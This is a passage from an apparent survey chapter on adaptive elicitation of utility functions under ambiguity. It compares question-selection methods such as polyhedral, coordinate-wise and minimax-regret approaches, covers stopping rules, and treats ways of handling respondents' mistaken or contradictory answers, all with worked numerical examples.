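The experiments also do not compare the method with Armbruster and Delage's, which assumes expected utility and should need fewer answers when that assumption is correct. Under expected utility, a respondent who prefers 50 for certain to a 70% chance of 100 must also prefer a 50% chance of 50 to a 35% chance of 100, because independence implies that halving the chances of winning in both options preserves the preference. Someone who ranks options by the average of their lowest and mean payoffs would share the first preference but reverse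 the second, so the wider method cannot infer one from the other and needs another question. A simulation with respondents of both kinds could measure how many extra questions the wider method needs, and how much worse the decisions become when an analyst wrongly assumes expected utility.

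## Deciding which questions to ask

Each question takes the respondent time and effort, and Chen and colleagues note that asking too many can also make the answers less reliable. An analyst can judge a question by how much it shrinks the ambiguity set or by how much it improves the decision, and the best question under one criterion may not be the best under the other.

### Shrinking the set or improving the decision

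In the running example, two answers left a triangle of possible values for a = u(25) and b = u(50), with corners (0.35, 0.7), (0.5, 0.7) and (0.5, 1). The decision maker has to choose between S, which pays 50 for certain, and M, which pays 25 or 100 with equal probability.

Suppose the analyst next offers a choice between 50 for certain and a gamble that pays 100 with probability p and nothing otherwise. The answer cuts the triangle along the line b = p. The part above the line has area (1 − p)²/4, which is half of the triangle's area when p is about 0.79, so with that p either answer removes half of the remaining area.

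The analyst could instead ask the respondent to choose between S and M. S is better when b is at least 0.5 + 0.5a, which is true in 89% of the triangle. If every point is equally likely, this question leaves 80% of the area on average, compared with 50% for the question with p = 0.79, but either answer settles the decision. The question with p = 0.79 settles it only if the respondent takes the 50, because b is then at least 0.79 and M is never worth more than 0.75. If the respondent takes the gamble, either S or M could still be better.

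The choice between the two aims depends on how the analyst will use the answers. An automated investment service that will manage a client's money for years has a reason to learn the whole utility function, because its future decisions are not yet known. For a single choice between two options, most of that knowledge is unnecessary.

Asking respondents to compare their real options directly is only useful if they can answer. People often need advice because those options are too numerous or too complicated to compare. Questions about simple gambles are easier to answer, but the analyst then has to work out what the answers imply for the decision.

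Learning the whole function is also slow when it has many unknown values. Ten questions that each halve the set of possible functions reduce its volume to about a thousandth. If the set keeps its shape, its width falls to about 1/32 of what it was with two unknown values, but only to half with ten.

### Random questions and halved ranges

The simplest method is to draw pairs of prospects at random, but many of the questions are useless. If the analyst draws p uniformly between 0 and 1 for the question about 50, 70% of the draws are below 0.7, where the earlier answers already imply that the respondent will take the 50.

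The random utility split draws only the sure amount at random. The analyst finds the lowest and highest utilities that the remaining functions give to this amount. The question then offers the sure amount against a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, with the probability of the best outcome set midway between those two utilities. Since the gamble's expected utility equals this probability, either answer halves the range. For 50, the range is 0.7 to 1, so the question is 50 for certain or an 85% chance of 100. However, halving the range of one utility does not halve the set of remaining functions, and here the two answers would leave 25% and 75% of its area.

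In Armbruster and Delage's random relative utility split, the analyst draws a gamble's two outcomes at random and uses the amount halfway between them as the sure option. The analyst rescales each utility function so that the gamble's outcomes have utilities 0 and 1, and again sets the probability of the better outcome to the middle of the sure amount's possible utility range. If the draw gives 0 and 50, the sure amount is 25, whose relative utility a/b lies between 0.5 and 0.71, so the analyst offers 25 for certain or a 61% chance of 50. The analyst can use such questions to explore the function's shape over a small part of its range, which comparisons with the best and worst outcomes allow only indirectly.

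Both methods may draw an amount whose utility the analyst already knows fairly well. Chen and colleagues propose the maximum utility split, which instead asks about the amount with the widest range of possible utilities. Their example uses a concave utility function on amounts from 0 to 1, with a slope of at most 10. Before any answers, the widest range is at 0.1, where utility can be anything from 0.1 to 1, so the method offers a choice between 0.1 for certain and a 55% chance of 1. The simulated respondent takes the sure amount, which removes half of the area between the lowest and highest possible utility curves. If the first amount is instead drawn at random and turns out to be 0.7, the choice is between 0.7 for certain and an 85% chance of 1, and the answer removes only a sixth of that area.

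Finding the widest range takes some work because the width can rise and fall several times between the worst and best outcomes. But between two neighboring amounts already asked about, the lowest possible curve is a straight line and the highest consists of at most two straight lines. The analyst can find these lines with linear programs, locate the widest gap in each interval, and choose the widest of these. If the analyst assumes only that the function is increasing and has a limited slope, each piece of the curves is either flat or as steep as the limit allows.

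Chen and colleagues prove that this method eventually identifies the true function if the respondent makes no mistakes and the assumed slope limit is correct. They also give a number of questions that is always enough, but it is about 4,400 for a slope limit of 10 and an error of at most 0.1, so the proof does not guarantee this accuracy from a questionnaire of ordinary length. In their simulated example, the method shrank the set much faster than random split or a polyhedral method. They also report better results in a simulated investment service.

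### Cutting through the centre

Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004) developed the polyhedral method in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, a work on market research. Each product has a list of features, and a customer's utility for the product is the sum of the weights that the customer gives to its features. The customer's answers restrict the weights to a polyhedron. The method chooses each question in four steps:

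1. Find the analytic centre of the polyhedron, which is the point that maximizes the product of the distances to its sides.
2. Fit an ellipsoid around the centre to approximate the polyhedron's shape, and follow its longest axis in both directions to the boundary. The two end points are two very different sets of weights that both fit the answers.
3. For each end point, find the product with the highest utility under those weights, considering only products whose utility at the centre is at most D. If the two products are the same, draw a new value of D at random and try again.
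4. Ask the customer to choose between the two products, and remove the weights that conflict with the answer.

The limit D makes the two products about equally good for a customer with the central weights, so the cut passes near the centre and either answer rules out a sizeable share of the possible weights. The end points make the products appeal to different kinds of customer, so the cut tends to run across the longest axis, along which the weights are most uncertain.

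In the running example, the analytic centre is a = 0.45 and b = 0.8. Someone with these utilities would be indifferent between 50 for certain and an 80% chance of 100, so asking the decision maker to choose between these options cuts the region through its centre. One answer leaves 44% of the area and the other leaves 56%. Any line through the centre of a triangle leaves at least four ninths of the area on each side, so no such cut can be much less even than this one.

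The rule of cutting across the longest axis is less well defined, because lengths and angles depend on how the analyst represents the utility functions. If the analyst plots u(25) against u(50), the longest axis is close to vertical. A cut at right angles to it corresponds to a choice between a prospect with a 23% chance of 25 and a 77% chance of 50, and another with a 72% chance of 100. Plotting the increases a and b − a instead gives the same triangle of functions a different longest axis, and the cut at right angles becomes b − a = 0.35. The recommended question therefore depends on the plot, although the centre represents the same utility function in both.

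### Adapting the method to utility over money

The polyhedral method needs a utility function that is linear in the features of the options. Utility is usually not linear in money, but a function made of straight lines between breakpoints is linear in the increases in its value from one breakpoint to the next. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, apply the method to these increases. They assume only that the function is increasing and that the decision maker's choices follow expected utility. The analyst doesn't need to know whether the function is concave or S-shaped, where it bends, or how steep it can be.

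The straight lines cause a problem that doesn't arise with product features. If a question uses an amount between breakpoints, a correct answer can rule out the true function, as in the earlier example with 75 for certain. Zhang and colleagues call this a direction error and prevent it by adding the amounts in each question to the breakpoints.

Each of their questions offers a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with two outcomes. They try ten evenly spaced values of D, instead of drawing one at random, and keep the question whose cut is closest to perpendicular to the longest axis. The new breakpoints come mostly from the sure amounts and tend to gather where the current estimate of the function is steep, which makes the approximation finer where utility changes quickly.

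Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated respondent who had an S-shaped utility function and made no mistakes. The table shows the largest error of the function at the analytic centre, which serves as a single best estimate, and the widest range of utilities still possible at any breakpoint.

| Questions | Largest error of the central estimate | Widest remaining range |
|---|---|---|
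| 10 | 0.191 | 0.994 |
| 30 | 0.117 | 0.592 |
| 50 | 0.056 | 0.424 |
| 100 | 0.054 | 0.293 |

After ten questions, the utility of at least one amount could still be almost anything between 0 and 1. The central estimate was much more accurate than this range suggests, but an analyst with a real respondent can see only the range, not the error. A decision based on the worst function in the set would also have to allow for the whole range. These figures come from one utility function, so they show little about how results vary between people.

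The ranges are wide partly because the analyst assumes so little. In another example, Zhang and colleagues found that 50 questions from the random relative utility split reduced the set effectively when the analyst knew either the function's shape or its slope limit. When the analyst knows neither, they learn little about nearby amounts from an answer about one amount, and the random questions become much less informative. An analyst with good reason to assume risk aversion should therefore do so.

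Zhang and colleagues also propose a second type of question. Like the maximum utility split, it compares the breakpoint with the widest range to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, but it sets the probability at the central estimate instead of the middle of the range. For 50 in the running example, the probability is 80% instead of 85%. They suggest alternating between the two types, so that the cuts pass through the centre but no single amount remains very uncertain for long.

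### Cuts at right angles

*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* gives two reasons why Toubia and colleagues' method is not guaranteed to reach the true function. Consecutive cuts can be almost parallel, so they keep reducing the uncertainty in one direction but not in the others. The ellipsoid also gives no control over how far apart the remaining functions can be.

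In the coordinate-wise method, the analyst first decides where to cut the ambiguity set and then constructs questions that produce those cuts. In each round, the analyst finds the smallest ball that contains the set and makes one cut through the ball's centre for each unknown, with all the cuts at right angles to one another. With d unknowns, each round multiplies the radius of the smallest ball by at most √(1 − 1/d).

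Two rounds of two questions are enough to halve the radius when there are two unknowns, but with ten unknowns the guarantee requires 14 rounds of ten questions, or 140 in total. The radius can shrink much faster than this, but a proof of convergence may still be little help in judging a questionnaire short enough for a person to finish.

For a utility function over money, the method runs several rounds with fixed breakpoints, then adds a breakpoint in the middle of the widest interval and continues. One test used a simulated respondent whose true utility function was concave on amounts from 0 to 4. The method used a known limit on the function's slope but did not assume concavity. After 100 questions, the remaining functions differed from the true one by up to 0.20 at some amount, but by no more than 0.014 on average over all amounts. With different starting breakpoints, these figures were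 0.24 and 0.017 after 88 questions. The large differences were confined to small parts of the range, so how much they matter depends on whether the decision involves those amounts.

The starting breakpoints mattered more in the early rounds. The average difference fell below 0.025 after 54 questions in one test and after 80 in the other. In the faster test, the widest interval happened to be where the utility function was steepest, so the first new breakpoints went where they were most useful.

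Toubia and colleagues' method was compared with the coordinate-wise method on a long, narrow ambiguity set with two unknowns. Its first four cuts were nearly parallel. They left the range of utilities at one amount unchanged, but narrowed the ranges at two other amounts faster than the coordinate-wise method did. After 12 questions, the methods did not differ significantly.

A larger test simulated 100 customers choosing between wireless headsets that differed in price, battery life, comfort and noise cancellation. Each customer answered 30 questions. After about ten questions, the coordinate-wise method had identified which features each customer liked and disliked. It generally estimated utilities better than Toubia and colleagues' method, although its worst-case error was larger after four questions.

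The test then used each customer's answers to set the highest price at which they would choose the new headset over a competitor's under all the remaining weights. With both methods, this price approached the best possible one as customers answered more questions, and the coordinate-wise method generally got closer with the same number of questions. However, the customers' weights for price, battery life and comfort came from narrow distributions around the same three values, so the test provides little evidence about customers with unusual preferences.

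Choosing the cuts first can produce strange questions. In one worked example, the first question is a choice between a 75.1% chance of 0.5 and a gamble with a 24.6% chance of 1.5 and a 0.3% chance of 2.5, with nothing otherwise in both cases. A simulated respondent calculates the expected utilities exactly, but a person would probably ignore the 0.3% or give it too much weight. Questions with many outcomes may lead to more mistakes, as acknowledged in the work itself.

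### When the respondent also distorts probabilities

These methods assume that the respondent gives a 70% chance a weight of 0.7. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, from November 2026, extends adaptive questioning to cumulative prospect theory, where the weight the respondent gives each probability is also unknown.

This makes the task harder, as the running example shows. Under cumulative prospect theory, a gamble that pays 100 with probability p and nothing otherwise has value w(p), where w is the respondent's weighting function. Someone who prefers 50 for certain to a 70% chance of 100 reveals only that b ≥ w(0.7). If this person treats a 70% chance as if it were 55%, b could be as low as 0.55, so the analyst was wrong to infer that b ≥ 0.7. More questions of this form can compare utilities with probability weights, but cannot determine either without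 further assumptions.

An idea from Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe's *Eliciting von Neumann–Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (1996) can separate the two. The analyst asks two questions that use the same probability p:

- a chance p of 50 and otherwise nothing, or a chance p of 25 and otherwise 10
- a chance p of 100 and otherwise nothing, or a chance p of 50 and otherwise 10

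Suppose the respondent takes the riskier option in the first question and the safer one in the second. Then the possible gain from 25 to 50 outweighs losing the 10, but the possible gain from 50 to 100 does not. The weight of p and the value of the 10 are the same in both questions, so b − a must be at least 1 − b, whatever the weighting function is. The analyst has learned something about utility alone, but this took two answers, and other pairs of answers would not have supported such a conclusion.

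### Choosing questions for the decision

Wang and Boutilier, in their work on incremental utility elicitation, choose questions to reduce minimax regret, the largest possible loss from the best available recommendation. They use standard gambles, which compare a sure outcome with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. For each possible question, the analyst finds the new recommendation and its largest regret under each answer, then scores the question by those regrets.

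After the two answers in the running example, the recommendation is S, with a largest regret of 0.05. The table scores four possible next questions by the larger of the two regrets that could remain after the answer.

| Question | Area left if the respondent picks the first or second option | Largest regret that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 for certain or a 79% chance of 100 | 49% or 51% | 0.05 |
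| 50 for certain or an 85% chance of 100 | 25% or 75% | 0.05 |
| 50 for certain or a 71.4% chance of 100 | 91% or 9% | 0.036 |
| S or M | 89% or 11% | 0 |

The question that halves the area cannot guarantee any reduction in regret. If the respondent takes the gamble, it is still possible that a = 0.5 and b = 0.7, in which case S is 0.05 worse than M. Among questions that offer a choice between 50 for certain and a chance of 100, the best one for the decision sets that chance at about 71.4%. If the respondent takes the gamble, the recommendation changes to M, and the largest regret is 0.036 whichever option they choose. But this question is almost useless for learning the function, because the respondent will take the 50 in 91% of cases.

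If questions are scored by the worse of their two answers, all the questions here that offer 25 for certain or a chance of 100 get the same score, because none can guarantee less regret. Some may still help. The analyst can break such ties by averaging over the two answers, but this requires some estimate of how likely each answer is. Wang and Boutilier compared several scoring methods and found one that worked particularly well in practice.

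Looking only one question ahead can also miss two questions that are useful together but not separately. Considering every sequence of questions would avoid this, but the number of possible sequences grows very quickly with their length.

Boutilier and colleagues (2006) apply similar ideas to products with many features. In one of their strategies, the system takes the product it would currently recommend and the rival that could beat it by the most, then asks about the most uncertain part of the utility function that affects either product. In another, it asks about the most uncertain part of the whole utility function. The first strategy ignores features that neither product has, however little is known about the customer's opinion of them. In their simulations, several strategies needed few questions and were fast enough to use while a customer waited.

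Vayanos and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, choose questions and recommendations as parts of one optimization problem. For a questionnaire q, a pattern of answers r and a recommendation x, they solve

max over q of min over r of max over x of min over u in U(q, r) of E[u(x)],

where U(q, r) contains the functions that fit the answers. The analyst picks the questions, assumes the least helpful answers, makes the best recommendation for them, and values it under the worst remaining function. Another version minimizes regret. Their method can design all the questions in advance or choose them one at a time.

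The two versions can differ on whether another question is worth asking. In the running example, S has a worst-case utility of 0.7 after the two answers. The utility function with a = 0.4 and b = 0.7 gives both S and M a utility of exactly 0.7. Every question has at least one answer that keeps this function in the set, so no question can guarantee a higher worst-case utility. Asking the respondent to choose between S and M therefore has no value by this measure, but it is ideal by the regret measure because it removes all possible loss.

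In tests on synthetic data, Vayanos and colleagues found that their method gave better recommendations than earlier methods, as measured by worst-case utility, worst-case regret and the worst possible rank of the recommended option. They also showed how a homelessness agency could use it to choose a policy for allocating scarce housing. Such an agency has one important decision to make among a few policies, so it has little use for a precise utility function that also covers policies nobody is considering.

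### Fixed or adaptive questionnaires

A fixed questionnaire asks everyone the same questions, while an adaptive one chooses each question based on earlier answers. Suppose the analyst knows only that u(50) is between 0.5 and 1, and narrows the range by asking the decision maker to choose between 50 for certain and some chance of 100. Ten fixed questions with evenly spaced probabilities divide the range into 11 intervals, each about 0.045 wide. Ten adaptive questions that each halve the range leave an interval about 0.0005 wide, and just four leave a narrower interval than the ten fixed questions do.

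Choosing questions adaptively has a smaller advantage when the questions cover many different amounts, but it still avoids asking what earlier answers already imply. This matters because a respondent bored by obvious questions may pay less attention to difficult ones.

Adaptive questionnaires are more vulnerable to early mistakes. Chen and colleagues point out that a wrong answer can permanently rule out the true function and lead to poor questions afterwards. Suppose u(50) is really 0.9, but the respondent misreads the first question and chooses a 75% chance of 100 over the certain 50. This answer implies that u(50) is at most 0.75, so all later questions use lower probabilities. The respondent correctly takes the 50 in all nine remaining questions, and the estimate ends just below 0.75. The answers are consistent with one another, although nine identical choices in a row should make the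 analyst suspicious.

With the ten fixed questions, a similar mistake is easier to spot. The respondent might choose a 73% chance of 100 over the 50 but then choose the 50 over a 77% chance of 100. These answers cannot both be correct, but the other eight questions still provide useful information. An adaptive method can get some of this protection by occasionally repeating an earlier question in a different form, though it then learns less from the rest.

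Computing time also favours fixed questionnaires, because the respondent doesn't have to wait for the analyst to process each answer. Zhang and colleagues' method solves ten pairs of optimization problems for every question, and the problems grow as it adds breakpoints. For the wider class of quasi-concave choice functions, Wu and colleagues' sorting algorithm is too slow to rerun between questions once the questionnaire is long. But a good fixed questionnaire can also be difficult to design. Ten questions with two possible answers each can be answered in 1,024 ways, and an optimal design has to account for all of them.

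The coordinate-wise method lets the analyst ask questions in batches. All the cuts in a round pass through the same centre, and their directions do not depend on the answers within the round, so the analyst can prepare the whole round at once and compute only between rounds. The drawback is that earlier answers in a round may make later questions redundant, though a redundant question can still serve as a check on those answers.

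### When to stop

Most methods for learning the utility function stop when the ambiguity set is small enough or the questions run out. If no two remaining functions differ by more than ε at any amount, the analyst can choose the best option under any of them and lose at most 2ε in expected utility. But to guarantee a loss of at most 0.05 this way, the functions would have to agree to within 0.025. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the widest range was still 0.293 after 100 questions.

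A limit on regret is usually easier to meet. The analyst can stop as soon as one option has a maximum regret of zero. If the maximum regret is positive but small, it is an upper limit on the benefit of asking more questions, and the analyst can compare it with the effort of answering another one.

In the running example, recommending S without another question could lose up to 0.05 in expected utility. A decision maker with a = 0.5 and b = 0.7 would consider M no better than receiving 58.3 for certain, so the loss in money is at most about 8. This might justify another question if the amounts are in thousands of dollars, but hardly if they are in dollars. If every point in the triangle is equally likely, S is the wrong choice in only 11% of cases, and the average loss is about 0.002 in expected utility. An analyst who trusts those probabilities would stop asking questions earlier than one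 who wants a guaranteed limit on the loss.

If the decision maker wants to stop before the regret is acceptable, the analyst can use the last question to compare the two leading options directly, provided they are simple enough to judge. Otherwise the analyst should report how large the regret could be, so that the decision maker can decide whether to continue. A small figure is reliable only if the earlier answers were correct, because one mistake can rule out the utility functions under which the recommendation is poor.

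## Dealing with mistaken and contradictory answers

The methods described so far treat every answer as correct. But respondents misread questions, lose concentration and change their minds, and an inequality based on a mistaken answer can exclude the respondent's utility function. Such a response error may leave the ambiguity set empty, or leave a set that looks normal but no longer contains the right function.

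### Visible and hidden errors

In the running example, the respondent took 50 for certain over a 70% chance of 100, so b = u(50) is at least 0.7. Suppose they later take a 60% chance of 100 over 50 for certain, which implies b ≤ 0.6. No utility function satisfies both inequalities, so the set of consistent functions is empty and at least one answer is wrong.

A hidden error is more dangerous. Suppose the respondent's true utilities are a = u(25) = 0.45 and b = 0.65, and they took the 50 by mistake. Their other answer, a ≤ 0.5, is correct. The two answers leave the same triangle, so minimax regret still recommends S (50 for certain) over M (an even chance of 25 or 100), with a supposed maximum loss of 0.05. This respondent actually loses 0.075, because M is worth 0.725 to them and S only 0.65.

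The two answers alone don't reveal the mistake. Asking about a 68% chance would expose it, but an adaptive questionnaire normally skips that question as redundant.

### How often people contradict themselves

Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, report that people who face the same risky choice again give the same answer about 75–85% of the time on average. They take this figure from an experiment by Hey (2001), *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*. Hey found that the noise in such choices fades with repetition for some people but not for others, so an average rate may be a poor guide to any one respondent.

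Consistency is not the same as accuracy, because someone can give the same wrong answer twice. If each answer is correct with probability q and errors are independent, two answers to the same question agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

For 80% consistency, the probability q that a single answer is correct is about 0.89, and the probability that ten answers are all correct is q¹⁰, or about 0.30. This probability is about 0.21 for 75% consistency and 0.43 for 85%. A hard ambiguity set built from ten answers would therefore usually contain at least one false inequality.

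The analyst could ask each question three times and use the majority answer. Under the same assumptions, this raises the chance of ten correct results from 0.30 to about 0.70, but the questionnaire grows to 30 questions. Repeating questions also doesn't correct a mistake that the respondent makes every time, for instance because of how the question is framed.

Errors are more likely in some questions than in others. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022), a survey of experiments, reports that people change their answers almost only when neither option is clearly better. Adaptive methods select exactly these questions, so adaptive questionnaires may have an above-average error rate. But a mistake between nearly equal options excludes the true function by only a small margin, so allowing a small tolerance can keep that function in consideration.

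### Relaxing the inequalities

The simplest repair gives each comparison some slack. If the respondent chose W_k over Y_k in question k, the analyst requires

E[u(W_k)] + s_k ≥ E[u(Y_k)], with s_k ≥ 0 and s₁ + … + s_K ≤ Γ.

Here s_k is the size of the error in answer k, and Γ is the largest total error allowed. The constraints are linear in the utilities and the errors s_k together, so the set is still convex and the earlier linear programs still work. Another linear program finds the smallest Γ that makes the set nonempty. For the contradictory answers b ≥ 0.7 and b ≤ 0.6, this smallest Γ is 0.1.

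A budget of 0.1 leaves every b between 0.6 and 0.7, since the error can be split between the two answers in any proportion. This budget assumes that the errors are about as small as they could be. If the true value of b is 0.85 and the later answer was a blunder, the analyst needs a budget of 0.25 to keep the true function in the set.

Slack leaves more uncertainty about the respondent's preferences even when the answers are consistent. With only the respondent's original two answers, a budget of 0.1 almost triples the area of the remaining region, from 0.0225 to 0.067, and doubles the largest possible loss from choosing S, from 0.05 to 0.1. But the region now includes the respondent with a = 0.45 and b = 0.65, whose loss of 0.075 is within the new limit.

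To choose Γ, the analyst can repeat a few questions with slightly different probabilities. If the respondent chooses inconsistently between 50 for certain and a chance of 100 when that chance is between 65% and 75%, errors of about 0.05 per answer are plausible. The budget should grow with the number of questions. Questions about small amounts may need tighter individual limits, because a slack of 0.05 is much larger relative to the differences in utility between those amounts. For the risk measures that Delage and Li study, the slack can be an amount of money, which is easier to interpret.

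### Misperceived amounts

An analyst may find it easier to say how badly people misjudge amounts of money than to choose a slack in units of utility. Suppose the respondent may perceive each outcome as up to Δ higher or lower than it is. Because utility is increasing, the explanation most favourable to the answer is that they overestimated every outcome of the chosen prospect and underestimated every outcome of the other. The answer then implies only

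E[u(W_k + Δ)] ≥ E[u(Y_k − Δ)],

with outcomes cut off at the ends of the scale. This is still linear in the utilities, but the shifted amounts become new breakpoints.

If the respondent perceives 0 and 100 correctly but may misjudge 50 by up to Δ, the contradictory answers require only that u(50 + Δ) ≥ 0.7 and u(50 − Δ) ≤ 0.6. An increasing concave function can satisfy both once Δ reaches about 3.9. However, each answer then gives less information about u(50). With Δ = 5, choosing 50 over a 70% chance of 100 implies only that u(55) is at least 0.7, so the lower bound on u(50) falls from 0.7 to about 0.64.

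The analyst could base Δ on the smallest difference in money that the respondent says they would notice or care about. Misjudged probabilities are simpler to handle in this example. If the respondent may perceive a 70% chance of 100 as anything from 65% to 75%, choosing the 50 implies b ≥ 0.65, which is the same bound that a slack of 0.05 gives.

### A limit on the number of wrong answers

Both of these repairs suit respondents who are slightly inaccurate. Someone who clicks the wrong button may instead make one large error among many perfect answers. The analyst can allow for this with a variable z_k that is 1 if answer k is wrong and 0 otherwise:

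E[u(W_k)] + z_k ≥ E[u(Y_k)], with z₁ + … + z_K ≤ ρK,

where ρ is the largest share of answers that may be wrong. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so setting z_k = 1 removes the inequality entirely. Dimitris Bertsimas and Allison O'Hair (2013), in *Learning Preferences Under Noise and Loss Aversion*, use integer optimization in this way to deal with human inconsistency in adaptive questionnaires.

The set is generally no longer convex. If one of the respondent's three answers may be wrong, b is either at most 0.6 or at least 0.7. A slack budget of 0.1 instead keeps only the values from 0.6 to 0.7. The table shows how the choice of repair affects the comparison between S and M, using all three answers.

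| Assumption about errors | Possible values of b | Largest regret of S | Largest regret of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total slack of 0.1 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Total slack of 0.25 | 0.5 to 0.85 | 0.125 | 0.138 |
| At most one wrong answer | 0.5 to 0.6, or 0.7 to 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Minimax regret picks M with the smaller slack budget and S in the other two cases. When the recommendation depends this much on an assumption about errors, the analyst should go back to the respondent before choosing a repair. Showing them the two conflicting answers side by side may quickly resolve the contradiction, as long as the analyst doesn't suggest which answer to change.

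The accuracy estimate of 89% gives a starting point for ρ. At that accuracy, ten independent answers contain at most two errors with probability 0.91, and at most three with probability 0.98. But if the analyst allows two errors, a conclusion must still hold after any two answers are removed, which is demanding for a short questionnaire. With the original two answers, allowing even one error leaves 99% of the area the analyst started with.

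Allowing for errors also makes computation harder. Thirty answers with up to three errors have 4,526 possible error patterns. An integer solver usually avoids checking them all, but the work can still grow quickly with the number of questions.

### Giving each answer a probability

A statistical model can use the fact that large errors are less likely than small ones. Random utility models assume that a noisy utility determines each choice, and they differ in how they describe the noise, as *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) explains. In Chen and Liu's model, the respondent evaluates a prospect W as

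E[u(W)] + ε,

where the error ε follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on one side. Its scale σ is larger for more erratic people. Each option gets its own independent error, and the respondent picks the option with the higher total. The difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution, so the probability of choosing W over Y is

1 / (1 + exp(−(E[u(W)] − E[u(Y)])/σ)).

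Suppose σ = 0.05 and the respondent chooses between 50 for certain and a 70% chance of 100. If b is really 0.65, they wrongly take the 50 with probability 0.27. If b is really 0.9, they wrongly take the gamble with probability 0.02.

The analyst then looks for the utility function and the scale that give the observed answers the highest probability, a method called maximum likelihood. Neither is known in advance, and dividing one unknown by the other would make the problem nonconvex. Chen and Liu avoid this by working with the rescaled utilities v_j = u(y_j)/σ at the breakpoints y₁, …, y_N and with γ = 1/σ. Let Z_k be 1 if the respondent chose W_k and −1 if they chose Y_k, and let p_kj be the probability of y_j under W_k minus its probability under Y_k. The convex program is

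maximize −Σ_k log(1 + exp(−Z_k Σ_j p_kj v_j))

subject to

- v₁ = 0, v_N = γ and 0 ≤ γ ≤ c,
- (v₂ − v₁)/(y₂ − y₁) ≥ … ≥ (v_N − v_{N−1})/(y_N − y_{N−1}) ≥ 0,
- (v₂ − v₁)/(y₂ − y₁) ≤ Lγ.

The slopes cannot rise or become negative, so the function is concave and increasing, and L limits its steepness. The constant c prevents the estimated noise from reaching zero. Dividing the solution v by γ gives the utility function. Joining the breakpoints with straight lines does not worsen the fit, because the probability of the answers depends only on the utilities of amounts that appear in the questions.

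For pairwise questions, the Gumbel assumption is convenient but not essential, because the log-likelihood is also concave in v when the two options have independent normal errors of equal variance. Chen and Liu warn that normally distributed errors generally make the problem nonconvex, which is true of many models with several options.

### What repeated answers reveal

Under this model, how inconsistently someone chooses indicates how strongly they prefer an option. Suppose a respondent chooses ten times between 50 for certain and a 70% chance of 100, then ten more times with the chance raised to 80%. The respondent takes the 50 eight times in the first set and four times in the second. The model fits these shares exactly with b ≈ 0.78 and σ ≈ 0.06.

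This estimate is much less certain than it looks. A common approximate 95% confidence region contains all values whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. Here that region runs from about 0.70 to 1, because a more erratic respondent with a higher b could plausibly have given the same answers. Twenty answers therefore narrow b to roughly the same range as a single choice of 50 over a 70% chance of 100 would if the analyst assumed that choice was not a mistake.

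The approaches give different results on the same twenty answers. A hard set is empty because no value of b fits every answer. The smallest slack budget that leaves any value is 0.2, and it leaves only b = 0.8, which is more precise than the data support. Doubling the budget to 0.4 gives a range from 0.70 to 0.825, still much narrower than the confidence region.

A relaxed set guarantees a result if the errors stay within the tolerance. A confidence region contains the true function with a chosen probability, provided that the noise model is right and there are enough answers for the approximation to work. Chen and Liu suggest an ambiguity set made up of the functions that fit almost as well as the best one, but leave this to future work. This region is convex in v and γ, so the analyst can use two convex programs to check whether every function in it ranks S above M.

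Maximum likelihood has a more basic problem with short questionnaires. If the answers contain no contradictions, their probability under any function that strictly fits them all approaches 1 as σ falls toward 0. The program then reduces the noise to the limit set by c, so the estimate depends on that limit. The hard set is more informative here because it contains all the functions that fit, although it doesn't account for hidden errors.

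At the other extreme, the best fit can have infinite noise, so the model treats each answer as a coin toss. This happens when no allowed utility function gives the chosen options a higher total expected utility than the rejected ones. One contradictory pair of answers can be enough. If the analyst has only the answers b ≥ 0.7 and b ≤ 0.6, the chosen options' total minus the rejected options' total is (b − 0.7) + (0.6 − b) = −0.1 for every utility function.

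### How accurate the fitted function is

Chen and Liu prove that if the questions are varied enough to identify the utility of every breakpoint, the estimated values of v approach the true ones as the number of answers K grows. The error at the breakpoints is then at most proportional to √(N/K). Adding breakpoints reduces the approximation error between them but increases this estimation error, so the analyst has to add questions faster than breakpoints. If the questions are redundant, the bound does not fall to zero no matter how many answers the analyst collects.

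Chen and Liu use this result to propose a questionnaire in rounds. In each round, the decision maker answers a set of questions that are as different from one another as possible, then one question that introduces a new amount. Ten rounds, starting with four breakpoints, would take 85 questions.

The bounds are much less useful as numerical guarantees. They contain the factor 2 + 2exp(2c), where c must be at least 1/σ. For a respondent with σ = 0.05, this factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁷. Chen and Liu suggest that the bounds could help to set the size of an ambiguity set around the fitted function, but a set that large would not exclude any candidate function.

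Their experiments use a simulated respondent with an exponential utility function on amounts from $0 to $100,000. With 50 breakpoints and up to 5,000 questions, errors fell as the number of questions grew, and fell faster under the assumption that utility was increasing and concave. Limiting the slope made little difference because the limit was loose. With 200 breakpoints, varied questions also did better than redundant ones. After 1,000 questions, the largest error in v was 0.154 with varied questions and 0.236 with redundant ones.

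These errors are large. The simulated respondent has σ = 10, while utilities run only from 0 to 1, so the true values of v never exceed 0.1. Setting every value to zero, without using any of the answers, would have given a smaller maximum error. The respondent is also far more erratic than the people in the consistency studies. Even when choosing between the best and worst outcomes, the easiest possible question, it picks the better option only 52.5% of the time. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how many questions a typical person would need to answer.

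Chen and Liu also compare estimating σ with fixing it at 1 or 100, and find that the errors with a fixed σ hardly shrink as answers accumulate. This is partly due to how they measure error. With σ fixed at 1, the highest value of v is 1 by construction, while the true highest value is 0.1, so the largest error cannot fall below 0.9. The result shows that a wrong σ gives wrong choice probabilities, but not how much it distorts the shape of the utility function.

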